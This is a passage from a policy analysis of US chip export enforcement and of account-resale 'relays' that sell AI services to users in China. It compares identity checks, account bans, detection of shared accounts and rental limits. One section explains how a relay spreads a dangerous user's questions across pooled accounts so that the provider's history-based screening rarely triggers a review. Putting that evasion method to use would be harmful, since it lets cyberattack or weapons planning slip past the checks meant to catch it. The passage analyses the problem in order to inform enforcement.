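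The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate the use of chips over a network. The House has passed it, and it was still under consideration in July 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Congress may instead restrict remote use through the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

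A law on access itself could matter most for data centres inside the United States, because the November export rule doesn't cover them. Such a law would also be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a BIS rule. But honest customers would have to prove who owns them, and operators in Malaysia and elsewhere would lose business.

### What identity checks and bans do to resellers

Identity checks hurt the cheapest part of the resale trade most. A new account's free credit sells for 75 cents, so opening accounts to sell the credit is unprofitable if a borrowed identity costs more than that. But a reseller who buys a $200 subscription could pay $20 for an identity and add only 10% to the first month's cost.

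Qian found that the identity checks have also led account merchants to sell identities, but nobody has measured how many are sold. The person whose identity documents a merchant uses may not understand what the account is for, and may be the first person the company or the police contact.

Account bans have had no visible effect on resale prices. Anthropic closed millions of accounts in the first half of 2026, but at least one relay charged about the same in October as was usual in May. If the bans had made accounts scarce, prices should have risen. However, Anthropic also increased its usage limits in that period, which lowered resellers' costs, so the bans may have kept prices from falling.

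Bans alone would make resellers' usual price unprofitable only if Anthropic closed most of their $200 accounts before they had used a full week's allowance.

To stop account resale, an AI provider has to recognise when many users share one account. Signs include constant use at all hours, unrelated projects running at once and the same payment card on many accounts. Honest customers can look similar, especially programmers who run several AI agents overnight. Suppose 1% of a million accounts belong to resellers, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,000 resellers and 9,900 honest customers. Resellers would also adapt by putting fewer people on each account, which they can afford at current usage limits.

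Lowering limits is a blunt measure, because they would have to be cut by nearly 80% to work. Anthropic could instead revive its paused plan to charge separately for automated use by other companies' programs. Relays depend on such use, but so do many honest developers.

AI companies could also share the card numbers, phone numbers and device identifiers they link to banned accounts. Many relays sell access to several companies' models, so one company's discovery could help the others. But if one company flagged an honest customer by mistake, that customer might lose access to every major service at once.

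Legitimate users already bear some of these burdens, which go beyond sudden suspensions. Osawa reported that the identity check puts Chinese founders' access at risk. Some of these founders may have companies and customers entirely outside China. Any company that collects passports and selfies also has to protect them from theft.

### Dangerous users behind a relay

AI companies look for dangerous requests partly by screening each one as it arrives. This still works on a relay's customers, because the company sees the text of each request. But some warning signs appear only in a person's history, because someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon could ask dozens of questions that each look harmless.

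A relay splits that history across many accounts. If a company reviews any account that sends five suspicious questions in a week, someone who asks 40 directly in that time will trigger a review. If a relay sends each of those questions to a random account in a pool of 100, the chance that any account receives five or more is about one in 200. Real relays may keep a customer on one account for longer, which makes detection easier. But that account also carries other people's requests, so the company may not realise that the suspicious ones came from the same person.

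The company also can't act against the right person, since closing the account only moves the dangerous customer to another account. Only the relay's operator knows who sent the questions, and the operator may not keep reliable records or answer a foreign investigator. A company that has identified a relay may therefore learn more by watching the accounts before closing them, though it risks continuing to serve a dangerous user in the meantime.

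### Comparing what each measure could remove

The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e smuggled in 2025 and ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million rented abroad. The percentages are assumptions, since nobody has tested these measures at scale.

| Measure | What it might remove | Who bears the cost | How evaders would adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter customer checks | 10–25% of yearly smuggling, or 50,000–120,000 H100e | Exporters and new companies | Better front companies |
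| Surprise inspections and return requests | 10–30%, or 50,000–140,000 H100e | BIS, auditors and data centres | Smaller orders, altered serial numbers |
| Location checks on all new exports, with no further sales to silent customers | 25–50%, or 120,000–240,000 H100e | Nvidia, and customers who fail by mistake | One-off buyers, disconnected chips |
| Limits on large rentals | 50–75% of rented chips, or 510,000–770,000 H100e | Data centres abroad and their suppliers | Small rentals, front companies, American data centres |
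| Identity checks and account bans | Few chips, but some convenience and cheap access | Honest users of AI services | Borrowed identities, larger account pools |

The figures in the first three rows shouldn't be added together, because several measures could stop the same scheme. Those measures also reduce only new smuggling, while rental limits can remove computing power that Chinese companies already use. Large rental contracts are easier to find, and about 27 contracts the size of Tencent's would make up the whole million.

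Some of that demand would move elsewhere. If Chinese companies lost 510,000 H100e of rented chips and smugglers replaced a fifth of them, smuggling would rise by about 100,000 H100e. That could cancel all the gains from stricter customer checks, so an enforcer who limits rentals needs to tighten checks on chip sales at the same time.

Closing relays would take very little computing power away from Chinese laboratories, as the estimate for Alibaba's exchanges showed. Moving ordinary customers to Chinese models could have a larger effect. If relays handle 100 trillion tokens a year, about four days of OpenRouter's traffic, that work would occupy roughly 14,000 H100s at the rate ChinaTalk assumes. Chinese companies would have to find those chips, though they would also gain the customers.
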